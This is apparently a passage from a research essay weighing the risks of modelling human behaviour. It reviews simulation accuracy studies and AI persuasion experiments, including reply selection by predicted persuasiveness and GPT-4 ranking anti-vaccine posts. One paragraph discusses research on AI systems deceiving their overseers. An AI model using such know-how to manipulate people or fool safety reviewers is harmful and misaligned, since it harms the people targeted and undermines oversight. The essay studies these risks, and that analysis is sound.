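Most research brings forward a discovery that would have been made anyway. The lead time gives a rough value for *c*. Suppose a project makes a manipulative technique available six months early, and defences make the technique useless five years after it appears. If every month in between is equally dangerous, the project is responsible for six months out of 60, so *c* is 0.1. If defences arrive after only one year, the same six months make *c* 0.5. The benefit works in the same way, except that a protective tool may have to be ready by a particular date. A test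 for manipulation that is ready a month before a company releases a dangerous system could be worth far more than one that is ready a month after.

Among other simplifications, the calculation treats the six quantities as separate, but one decision can change several of them at once. If the researchers released all their code, for instance, *q* might double to 0.8, while *c* rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and the safeguards stopped working. The benefit would double to 0.32 points, but the harm would rise to 0.5, so the project would now do more harm than good.

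The calculation also omits the false sense of security that a faulty protective tool could create. It does not count harms that leave existential risk unchanged, such as fraud against pensioners, or show who would bear them. A project that passes this test may still be a poor choice if the same researchers could have achieved more by working on AI that needs no human models.

Nobody can measure *b* or *h* precisely, so the calculation is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. If two reviewers disagree only about *c*, they can look at what other groups are already building instead of arguing about human modelling in general.

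### What companies would build anyway

Companies are already spending heavily on this technology. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reported the first large investment in Simile that year on 12 February, and the company's statement confirms the amount. In July, according to The Next Web, investors led by Greenoaks put in another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*, which draws on the company's announcement, says Simile wants to simulate all eight billion people on Earth and build a model that predicts how accurate each simulation will be.

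Customers seem to want Simile's product. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI* says that the company's revenue grew fivefold in the five months after launch and that it ran tens of millions of simulations for large companies. Bain is an investor in Simile, so it has an interest in presenting the company well. Bain lists a voter's reaction among the things Simile could help predict, and politics among the fields it could change.

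Simile also has well-funded rivals. The technology newsletter Newcomer reports that Aaru, which simulates customers' reactions, reached a valuation of nearly $1 billion, and that Humans&, which wants to build systems that learn and think like people, launched with $480 million. Established companies are using similar methods. For example, PYMNTS says U.S. Bank tests its advertising messages on simulated audiences before a campaign begins.

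If one university group didn't build a slightly better simulator of consumers, these companies would probably build it anyway, so *c* is small for such a project. *Cooperative AI*, an essay for newcomers to the field, uses the same reasoning to defend research on skills that could help with deception and extortion. It argues that since others are already developing those skills, cooperative-AI researchers can do more good by studying the skills and trying to promote their beneficial uses.

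However, existing investment doesn't reduce *c* to zero. A company usually keeps its best methods private and can turn away customers it distrusts. If academics publish an equivalent method with working code, fraudsters can use it for free. Without that publication, someone would still have discovered the method, but the fraudsters might not have gained access to it for years.

The money also only shows that investors expect these companies to succeed. The Next Web notes that the figure of 85 to 99 per cent accuracy for Simile comes from the company itself and that critics dispute the whole premise. If an academic group solved a problem the companies were stuck on, the group would be responsible for much more of the harm than the relative sizes of their budgets suggest.

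Academic research helped create this industry. Bain traces Simile to Smallville, the simulated town that Park built in 2023 with Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, and Simile says its own research pioneered the field. The value of *c* for an early demonstration like Smallville could have been high even though no company was selling anything similar. It was much lower for the next paper on the subject, after hundreds of millions of dollars had gone into the field.

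Many groups can also make the same excuse at once. Suppose ten groups are working on a method, and losing any one of them would delay it by only a few weeks. Each group can truthfully say that its own *c* is close to zero. But if all ten stopped, the method might not appear for a decade. A researcher deciding whether to take a job can reasonably use the small figure. A government or large foundation that can influence all ten groups should estimate *c* for them together.

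The same investment can also reduce *d*. If a company would soon build the protective tool anyway, a research group adds little by building it first. Suppose companies would otherwise have produced half of the hypothetical project's effects, good and bad. Then *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and *c* from 0.5 to 0.25, and the project raises risk by about 0.1 points instead of 0.19. With the other figures unchanged, the project reduces risk only if *d* is more than 3.5 times *c*.

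Existing investment helps the case for a project only if companies would supply the harmful uses more readily than the protective ones. That is plausible for some kinds of work. Companies will pay to learn which advertisement sells more medicine, but few will fund a test of whether their own chatbot misleads lonely customers. A group that builds such a test with an ordinary commercial simulator adds little to anyone's ability to manipulate people, and the test might not exist otherwise.

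Research on how AI systems could deceive their overseers is a harder case. If few companies have a reason to study the mistakes that safety reviewers make, *d* is high, but *c* is high for the same reason. Commercial interest may be growing, since Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* says organisations are starting to model regulators alongside customers and competitors. Researchers who take on this subject can't argue that someone else would have done it. They have to reduce the harm in other ways, such as publishing a test that shows whether reviewers were fooled while withholding the tricks that fooled them.

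### Unforeseen uses

Critics doubt that anyone can sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones in advance. In 2002, for example, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. Bostrom also listed surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk unless someone designs it very differently.

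Nielsen gives other examples on which thoughtful people disagree. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, which looks purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less reason to fear retaliation. A country that had vaccinated its own troops might be more willing to release a disease. A hostile government could likewise use a simulation that warns of a bank run to choose where to spread a rumour.

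Inventors have often been wrong about their own work. Sandberg says that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, was sure it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book to help develop the stealth bomber.

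Despite these failures, people can foresee some dangers. Sandberg argues that a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining features. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. Similarly, a system designed to rank messages by how far they change beliefs has an obvious use in manipulation. The uses of a general model of human behaviour are much harder to predict, which is a reason to treat such a model more cautiously than a narrow test.

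Developers can also use a protective label to justify work that mainly makes AI more powerful. A laboratory could describe a better model of human psychology as safety research because it might improve oversight, then use it to make its chatbot more engaging. Hendrycks and Mazeika would accept research on cooperation only if its "capabilities externalities" were limited, meaning the extent to which safety work also makes AI more capable in general. A funder could apply that limit by asking applicants which results they would need to publish for the protective use to work. A group that needs to release only a test and its scores has no protective reason to release the simulator behind them.

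Withholding a simulator doesn't contain it forever. Staff change jobs, and rivals can see from the published scores that the method works. Bostrom warned that once many people share a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard. Nielsen points out that some technologies stay with one supplier for a long time, as advanced chip-making machines have with the Dutch company ASML, but those machines are extraordinarily difficult to copy. A human model that fits on a laptop gives its makers a much shorter lead, and its protective use has to be in place before that lead runs out.

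Nielsen concludes that several independent groups should regularly reassess whether a line of work is still protective. For the invented project, such a group might find after two years that developers were ignoring the tool and that the chance of adoption had fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. This would reduce the expected benefit to 0.04 points. Even with *c* at 0.1, the project would raise risk by 0.03, and the funder should stop paying for it even if nobody had yet misused the results. Because published results cannot be recalled, the researchers would have good reason to find out whether developers wanted the tool before releasing the parts that could help a manipulator.

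## How accurately people can be modelled today

Models of populations already work well for some purposes, but models of individuals are much weaker. A government comparing quarantine rules, or a campaign comparing messages, needs to know how a population will respond on average, whereas a system that corrects one reviewer's ratings, or tries to deceive one engineer, has to predict that person.

### Predicting how populations respond

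The main evidence on populations comes from a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, play a range of Americans in each condition, and compared the simulated treatment effects with the real ones.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the experiments' real effects and were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. Memorization alone can't explain this, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't public before GPT-4's training data ended. Models that anyone can download also did well.

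A high correlation means that the model ranks effects well, but it can still get their size wrong. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign could correct for this by dividing every prediction by the right factor, but it would have to know that factor, which varies. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographic facts exaggerated the effects in five other experiments by a median factor of 8.2.

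Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments for the same purpose, such as 20 ways of encouraging people to exercise. The correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason is that treatments with the same purpose resemble each other, so their effects differ less. A campaign choosing among hundreds of versions of one message would face the same difficulty, whether the message was helpful or harmful, like the anti-vaccination posts the team also tested. Across the study, combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, according to Bickley.

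Newer models can forecast effects without simulating anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave them the plans that economists register before running a study and asked how large each effect would be. To keep the answers out of the training data, she used only papers that came out after that data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on an exam whose marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

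Astra also exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had. When one of its forecasts was 0.1 standard deviations larger than another, the real effect was on average about 0.086 larger. The models gave a range for each effect, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. A policymaker could use the width of the range to decide when to pay for a real trial. But Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when study plans were longer, and a government facing a sudden crisis may have only a rough plan.

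Models predict the average response to a treatment better than they predict who will respond. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor. For example, a message might persuade young people and annoy older ones. A model that predicts the average response well could therefore still be wrong about which message suits a particular group.

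### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Developers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with real survey answers, because they have no experiment to compare it with. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this check can mislead. Suppose people's support for a policy averages 60 points without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 61 both times is off by one point each time but misses the two-point effect. One that gives 50 and 52 is off by ten points each time but gets the effect exactly right.

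Li and Ji used three small, older language models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate change. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points on average, about as much as the predictions of simple statistical models fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of how much the experiment's treatments changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical models.

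The researchers then chose the prompt that produced the most realistic answers for people who had received no treatment, as a developer without experimental results would have to. That prompt included answers from similar people. It made the predicted treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

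The models did worst at predicting what people would do. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only 0.11. Among simulated ones, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt, as if most people acted on their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but predicted actions did not consistently. Larger models may do better, but their developers will need real experiments to find out.

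### Predicting one person's answers

In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that simulations based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers with 85 per cent accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is the share of answers the simulation matched, divided by the share the person repeated when they retook the survey two weeks later. The researchers made this adjustment because people change some of their own answers. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the simulation matches 68 per cent, it scores 85 per cent. Simulations given only demographic facts scored about 70 per cent.

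Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the unadjusted figures. They used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and removed those that overlapped with the interviews. When given a person's interview and their other survey answers, the simulation matched 72.8 per cent of that person's answers. Participants gave the same answer to 79.5 per cent of the questions when asked again.

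*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports a test of digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. To score each twin's answer, the researchers measured its distance from the person's answer as a share of the scale's range, then subtracted that from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

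| Basis of the prediction | American attitudes: exact matches | New studies: average closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 |
| No information about the person | 59.3% (the most common answer) | 0.734 (the language model alone) |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 |

In the new studies, the twins' advantage over random guessing came almost entirely from the language model's general knowledge of people. Hundreds of personal answers brought the twins' responses almost no closer to the real people's than demographic facts alone did. The personal answers slightly improved predictions of who would score higher than whom, raising the average correlation between twins and people from 0.145 to 0.197. The researchers compare the higher figure to the correlation between height and intelligence, and it accounts for about 4 per cent of the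 differences between people.

The twins were also poor at predicting averages. For a typical outcome, their average answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which is roughly the error you would get from surveying eight randomly chosen people.

The two tests probably disagree for several reasons. Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked about attitudes, often on subjects their participants had already discussed in interviews. They estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and useful clues to another four in ten. The twins had to predict reactions to new situations, and most of them ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best results.

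Park and colleagues' simulations were also less accurate at predicting things other than survey attitudes. Their participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The simulations with the most personal data predicted these choices no better than guessing the average choice in each game would have. A two-hour interview can therefore reveal a lot about what someone thinks of the government but very little about how they will behave when money is at stake.

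### Centaur and the dispute over it

Other researchers have trained models on large numbers of recorded choices instead of interviewing people. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes its model as a foundation model of human cognition, meaning a general model that others can adapt to many tasks. The model is Meta's Llama 3.1, trained further on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and Binz and colleagues reported that it also worked on unfamiliar tasks.

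Critics dispute that this makes Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mental mechanism that produces it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's output resembles human behaviour but falls outside the limits that theories of human learning place on the mind. Both criticisms describe what Anthis and colleagues call alienness.

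Other critics suspected that Centaur predicted people's choices from their earlier ones, without understanding the task. For example, a model can guess the next press if someone has pressed the left button ten times in a row. Some researchers found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions, or everything except the earlier choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this idea more thoroughly with 14 smaller models trained on the same data. Hiding what participants had seen and the results of their choices removed about three-quarters of the models' improvement from training, so the models had learned more than how people repeat themselves.

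Oh and Gobet found a more serious weakness when they tested models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. All 14 trained models beat the best model without the special training on experiments that were in the data, but only three did on the new ones. Digital twins built on Centaur itself also did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, though this may be partly because Centaur is based on an older Llama model.

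On familiar tasks, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could match a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur, so predicting choices in a well-studied task does not require a large model.

### How Chiron works

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, which combines models of individuals and populations. Ye and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available language model, and trained it on three tasks at once. They released Chiron for scientific research only.

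The first task is psychological measurement. Chiron reads a person's writing or questionnaire answers and estimates some of 109 psychological traits and states, such as anxiety, trust or impulse control. For example, it might estimate anxiety from an essay by someone who has lain awake worrying about their parents, and this estimate can then be compared with the writer's score on an anxiety questionnaire. Ye and colleagues took the estimates directly from Chiron's internal activity instead of having it write them out as text, because chatbots tend to give people flattering and very similar scores.

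The second task is predicting individual behaviour. The researchers show Chiron some of a person's records and train it to predict answers they have hidden. They also built this kind of exercise from blog posts. An AI model extracted each blogger's habits, interests and values. The researchers then hid a quarter of these traits and had Chiron choose each hidden one from four options.

The third task is simulating populations. Published experiments usually report the average and spread of answers, but not individual answers. Ye and colleagues therefore created virtual participants. They took answers from several language models and changed as few of them as possible until the group's average, spread and treatment effects matched the published figures. For example, if 100 people in a study rated a manager's fairness at 4.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, Ye and colleagues produced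 100 sets of answers with about the same average and spread.

All the virtual participants in one condition share the same prompt but give different answers, so Chiron learns how often each answer occurs in the group. The researchers simulate an experiment by drawing many answers from Chiron for each condition.

Training reduces a single combined penalty:

*L* = *L*(prediction) + 8 × *L*(measurement) + *L*(population)

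The measurement term is the average squared error in the trait scores. The other two terms are penalties for giving a low probability to the correct answer, like the one Kolluri and colleagues used. Because all three tasks train the same underlying model, what Chiron learns about someone's traits can help it predict their choices.

### What Chiron can predict

Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with three leading general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 29 areas of behaviour, most of them questionnaires. Chiron got about half of the hidden answers right, with an average accuracy of 0.504, while the general models scored between 0.393 and 0.418. They ran without step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better in normal use.

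Chiron's advantage came mostly from the kinds of material covered in its prediction training. In the 25 areas included in that training, it scored 0.522 for new people, compared with 0.425 for the best general model, a lead of almost ten percentage points. In the four areas left out, it scored 0.391, compared with 0.370, a lead of about two points. On the questionnaire for one of those four areas, Chiron and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same.

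Chiron's trait estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the general models. The estimates were still rough enough that an employer or a campaign that used them to sort individuals would put many in the wrong group.

Its largest improvement was in the size of experimental effects. Researchers often measure an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a message raises people's average support by 0.3 points and the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.2. If simulated people also move by 0.3 points but their standard deviation is only 0.3, *d* is 1.0. The effect looks five times as large in the simulation because the simulated people are too alike.

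Chiron's training on spread reduces this error. Its average error in *d* was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the general models. It also predicted the direction of 90 per cent of effects correctly, compared with 79 to 83 per cent for the general models. The comparison of effect sizes uses only 25 effects from eight studies, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

Chiron was also less likely to predict an effect. It correctly identified 14 cases where the human experiment had found no significant effect, while the other models identified between two and five. But it also missed more real effects, finding 20 where the others found 29 to 31. A government choosing an expensive policy might prefer Chiron because it gives fewer false alarms, but a safety team looking for any sign that a chatbot harms people might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real effects.

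Before Ye and colleagues trained it, the Qwen model had an average error in *d* of 0.80, smaller than that of any of the three leading models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable, which also makes their answers more uniform. More capable chatbots may therefore not simulate respondents better, even though newer models are better at forecasting effects directly.

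### Missing variety and stereotypes

Simulated people's answers vary too little in nearly every test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a language model given no information about the person than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. They were closer still to those of simulations given only demographic facts, which suggests that the twins relied heavily on stereotypes.

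Better data can reduce stereotyping. In Park and colleagues' test, simulations based on demographic facts matched the real person's answers 61 per cent of the time and a generic simulation's answers 75 per cent. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the real person 73 per cent of the time and the generic simulation 64 per cent. This required a long interview with every participant. A government simulating a whole country would usually have little more than demographic facts, as would a foreign intelligence service.

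Stereotyping also makes simulated people's attitudes follow their political ideology too closely. Among Park and colleagues' real participants, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in simulations based on demographic facts, and still 0.38 in simulations based on richer data. Simulations could therefore miss possible agreements between rivals, because a simulated conservative may reject a compromise that many real conservatives would accept.

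Simulated people are also often too rational. In the twin studies, they knew facts that their human counterparts did not and chose the textbook answer more often. In Park and colleagues' economic games, they stayed closer than real people to the choice that earned the most money. Richer personal data roughly halved the other seven distortions that the team measured but did not reduce this one. Further training on other people's choices made the simulated players too generous instead.

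### New questions and other countries

Special training helps most when a new task resembles the training tasks. This is true of Centaur, Chiron and the small system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. On familiar kinds of opinion survey, the small system correctly predicted which way groups differed 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. On new questions it did worse than Opus 5.5. It put about 4.7 per cent of answers in the wrong category, while Opus 5.5 misplaced 3.3 per cent.

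That system also shows that simulations can work outside the United States, at least in Europe, where there are many good surveys. Results elsewhere are more uneven. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 chose between possible results of 319 published field experiments. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, but did worse on experiments outside the West and on those about gender. In Li and Ji's climate data, the countries with the most realistic simulated answers were mostly not those with the most accurate simulated treatment effects. A simulation that matches a country's survey answers well therefore may not predict how people there will respond to a new policy.

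Predicting individuals abroad is also difficult. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models predict how 1,511 Serbians would react to social media posts. When the models had to choose between a like and a dislike, they scored 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than ignoring the person and the post. Simpler programs trained on the text scored 0.36. Bojić and colleagues conclude that the language models are not yet accurate enough to target individuals precisely.

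### Rare, high-stakes decisions

Many of the decisions that could cause or prevent an existential catastrophe are rare, such as a president deciding whether to strike first or a few engineers deciding whether to release a powerful AI system. None of the tests described here involved such decisions. Some model faults that matter little in a survey experiment could be decisive in these cases.

Most importantly, nobody can measure how wrong the simulation is. Even if historians found ten past crises similar enough for a test, a simulator that is right 70 per cent of the time in the long run would have about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine of them right. It could then be mistaken for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Language models are also trained on accounts of past crises, so they may reproduce the known outcomes instead of predicting them. In the twin studies, simulated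 people showed a well-known bias in the classic version of an experiment but not in a new version, which suggests that the model was repeating the published result.

Without enough cases to test, developers may judge simulations by whether their answers look realistic. Li and Ji's results show that this can be badly misleading. The problem is worse for crises because decision-makers need to predict people's actions, which Li and Ji's simulations got wrong most often.

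The next most serious fault is that simulated people vary too little, which matters because a small minority can determine how a crisis ends. Suppose willingness to obey a quarantine follows a bell curve, and people refuse if they are more than two standard deviations below the average. In a city of a million, about 23,000 people would refuse. Park and colleagues' simulations based on demographic facts had 70 per cent of the real spread in survey answers. A simulation with that spread and the correct average would predict only about 2,100 refusals. Their simulations based on interviews and surveys had 87 per cent of the real spread, which would raise the prediction to about 11,000. An epidemic that could be controlled if 2,100 people refused might get out of control if 23,000 did.

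The average is of little use when one person makes the decision. A language model simulating a particular president might mostly reproduce a general stereotype of presidents. Leaders leave a long public record, which may help, but they often write and speak to impress voters or mislead rivals. A simulation could be too rational and miss the mistakes that an exhausted or frightened leader would make. Simulated leaders can also be too aggressive, as in the nuclear-crisis experiments.

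By contrast, simulations' tendency to exaggerate effects matters less when people only need to rank options they can test later. For example, an emergency planner can use a simulation to suggest which groups might refuse a quarantine, then ask some of their members whether they would. A president who must decide within an hour whether an attack is coming can't check a simulation's prediction this way.

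These weaknesses also limit a system that has one chance to deceive a particular engineer. They matter much less to a fraudster, who can contact thousands of people and needs only a few to respond.

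## How much better human models add to manipulation

AI systems can persuade people without a detailed model of them, so their persuasiveness alone does not show how much human modelling contributes. Researchers have measured AI persuasiveness many times, but have tested much less often how much human models add to it.

### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supported the study. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

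The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

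AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of such work, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one of these studies, a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition from about 21 to about 40 per cent.

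Most of the change in people's opinions wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI systems did better than the debaters mainly because they wrote more, and faster. They replied within a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups.

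None of this requires a good model of the listener. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes another advantage AI has that doesn't depend on knowing the listener. A language model wrote all the replies in the experiments, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in persuading a machine.

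However, an AI system has to know something about British voters to produce dozens of claims that they find relevant. It learned this from human text, and nobody has tested an equally fluent system without such knowledge. These experiments therefore can't show how much implicit human models contribute. Researchers can only measure what happens when they give a system more information about people.

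### What personal information adds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They tested three ways to personalise the models' replies. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, into the prompt. The second was to train the language model on conversations that came with each participant's starting opinion and personal details such as age, gender and political party. The third was to have a separate model use the same kinds of information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

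Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The average conversation changed views by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the change. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, adding 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

Personalisation may have added so little because the same arguments work on most people, or because the models could not tell which arguments would work on whom. Suppose half of an audience are parents. Message A wins over 4 per cent of parents and nobody else, while message B wins over 4 per cent of the others and no parents. A campaign that sends everyone the same message wins over 2 per cent of the audience. If it chooses each person's message by guessing whether they are a parent, it wins over 2.4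 per cent when 60 per cent of its guesses are right, and 4 per cent when all of them are. Personalisation adds only 0.4 points with the poor guesses, although a perfect model would add another 1.6. But if message A worked equally well on everyone, and better than B, even a perfect model would add nothing.

How much better human models add to manipulation seems to depend on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which even randomly chosen messages changed opinions about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Opinions about an immigration policy clearly shifted only when the researchers matched messages to people. Velez and his co-authors say that such targeting has had modest effects overall.

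Companies can collect much more personal information than these experiments used. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a news report about a study of the memories that ChatGPT stores. The chatbot had created 96 per cent of them without the user asking, and 52 per cent contained "psychological insights". These figures do not show whether the insights were correct or would help anyone persuade the user. In the tests of digital twins, hundreds of a person's answers barely improved predictions of how they would react to something new. Better models of individuals could make personalisation more powerful, but collecting more data may not be enough to produce them.

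### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

Hackenburg and colleagues gained more from a human model that used no personal data beyond the conversation. They trained GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 conversations and measurements of how far each person's views had moved. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

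This added 2.32 points when one of two openly available Llama models did the persuading. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations, without using the predictor, added almost nothing.

With commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the predictor added only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. A standard approximation shows why that would reduce the benefit:

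gain ≈ *ρ* × *σ* × *m*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the drafts' predicted and real effects, and *σ* is the standard deviation of their real effects, a measure of how much they differ. *m* depends on the number of drafts. If their effects follow a bell curve, *m* is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 3.24 for 1,000.

If *σ* is 2 points and *ρ* is 0.5, choosing from 12 drafts gains about 1.6 points over picking one at random, and choosing from 1,000 gains about 3.2. A perfect predictor would gain about 3.3 points from only 12 drafts, so better human models can replace a lot of trial and error. But if *σ* is only half a point, even a perfect predictor choosing from 12 drafts gains just 0.8 points.

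Hackenburg and colleagues think their method could have gained more, because all the drafts at each turn followed the same persuasive strategy, which limited the variation the predictor could choose from. In the Llama experiments, the predictor also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had designed it to favour falsehoods. Selecting for persuasion can therefore produce more deception than the user intended.

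To train such a predictor, a manipulator needs records of what changed people's minds. An AISI policy prevents Hackenburg and colleagues from sharing most of the transcripts from their 2026 study, partly because others could use transcripts with measured effects to train persuasive systems.

### A test with anti-vaccine posts

A manipulator without such records could ask a general language model to predict which messages will work. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this kind of misuse in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper that was an early version of the *Nature* study of survey experiments. GPT-4 predicted how much anti-vaccine posts would lower people's intention to get vaccinated, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the measured effects. The five posts it ranked as most harmful lowered that intention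 by an estimated 2.77 points.

By the approximation above, a predictor with a correlation of 0.49 achieves about half the gain of a perfect one. A propagandist could get that gain from a general-purpose model, without running an experiment or training anything. During a deadly pandemic, posts chosen this way could make the disease harder to control.

But GPT-4 was responsible for only part of the 2.77 points. Even randomly chosen anti-vaccine posts might have done some harm, and an experienced campaigner might have picked several of the same five posts. The human model adds only the harm beyond what the campaigner's own choices would have caused. In the survey experiments, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average forecast of many people, so it would help a lone propagandist more than an organisation that could already ask a panel of forecasters.

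A propagandist could also have a chatbot write thousands of new posts and publish only those with the highest predicted harm. That would increase *m*, but it might reduce *ρ*, because the selected posts would include some whose harm the predictor had greatly overestimated. The test with existing posts therefore can't establish how well this would work.

### Elections and everyday conversations

Large effects in experiments have not yet led to obvious effects elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had such powerful persuasion technology, its results should be visible by now. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign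 used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, none of which gained much of a real audience.

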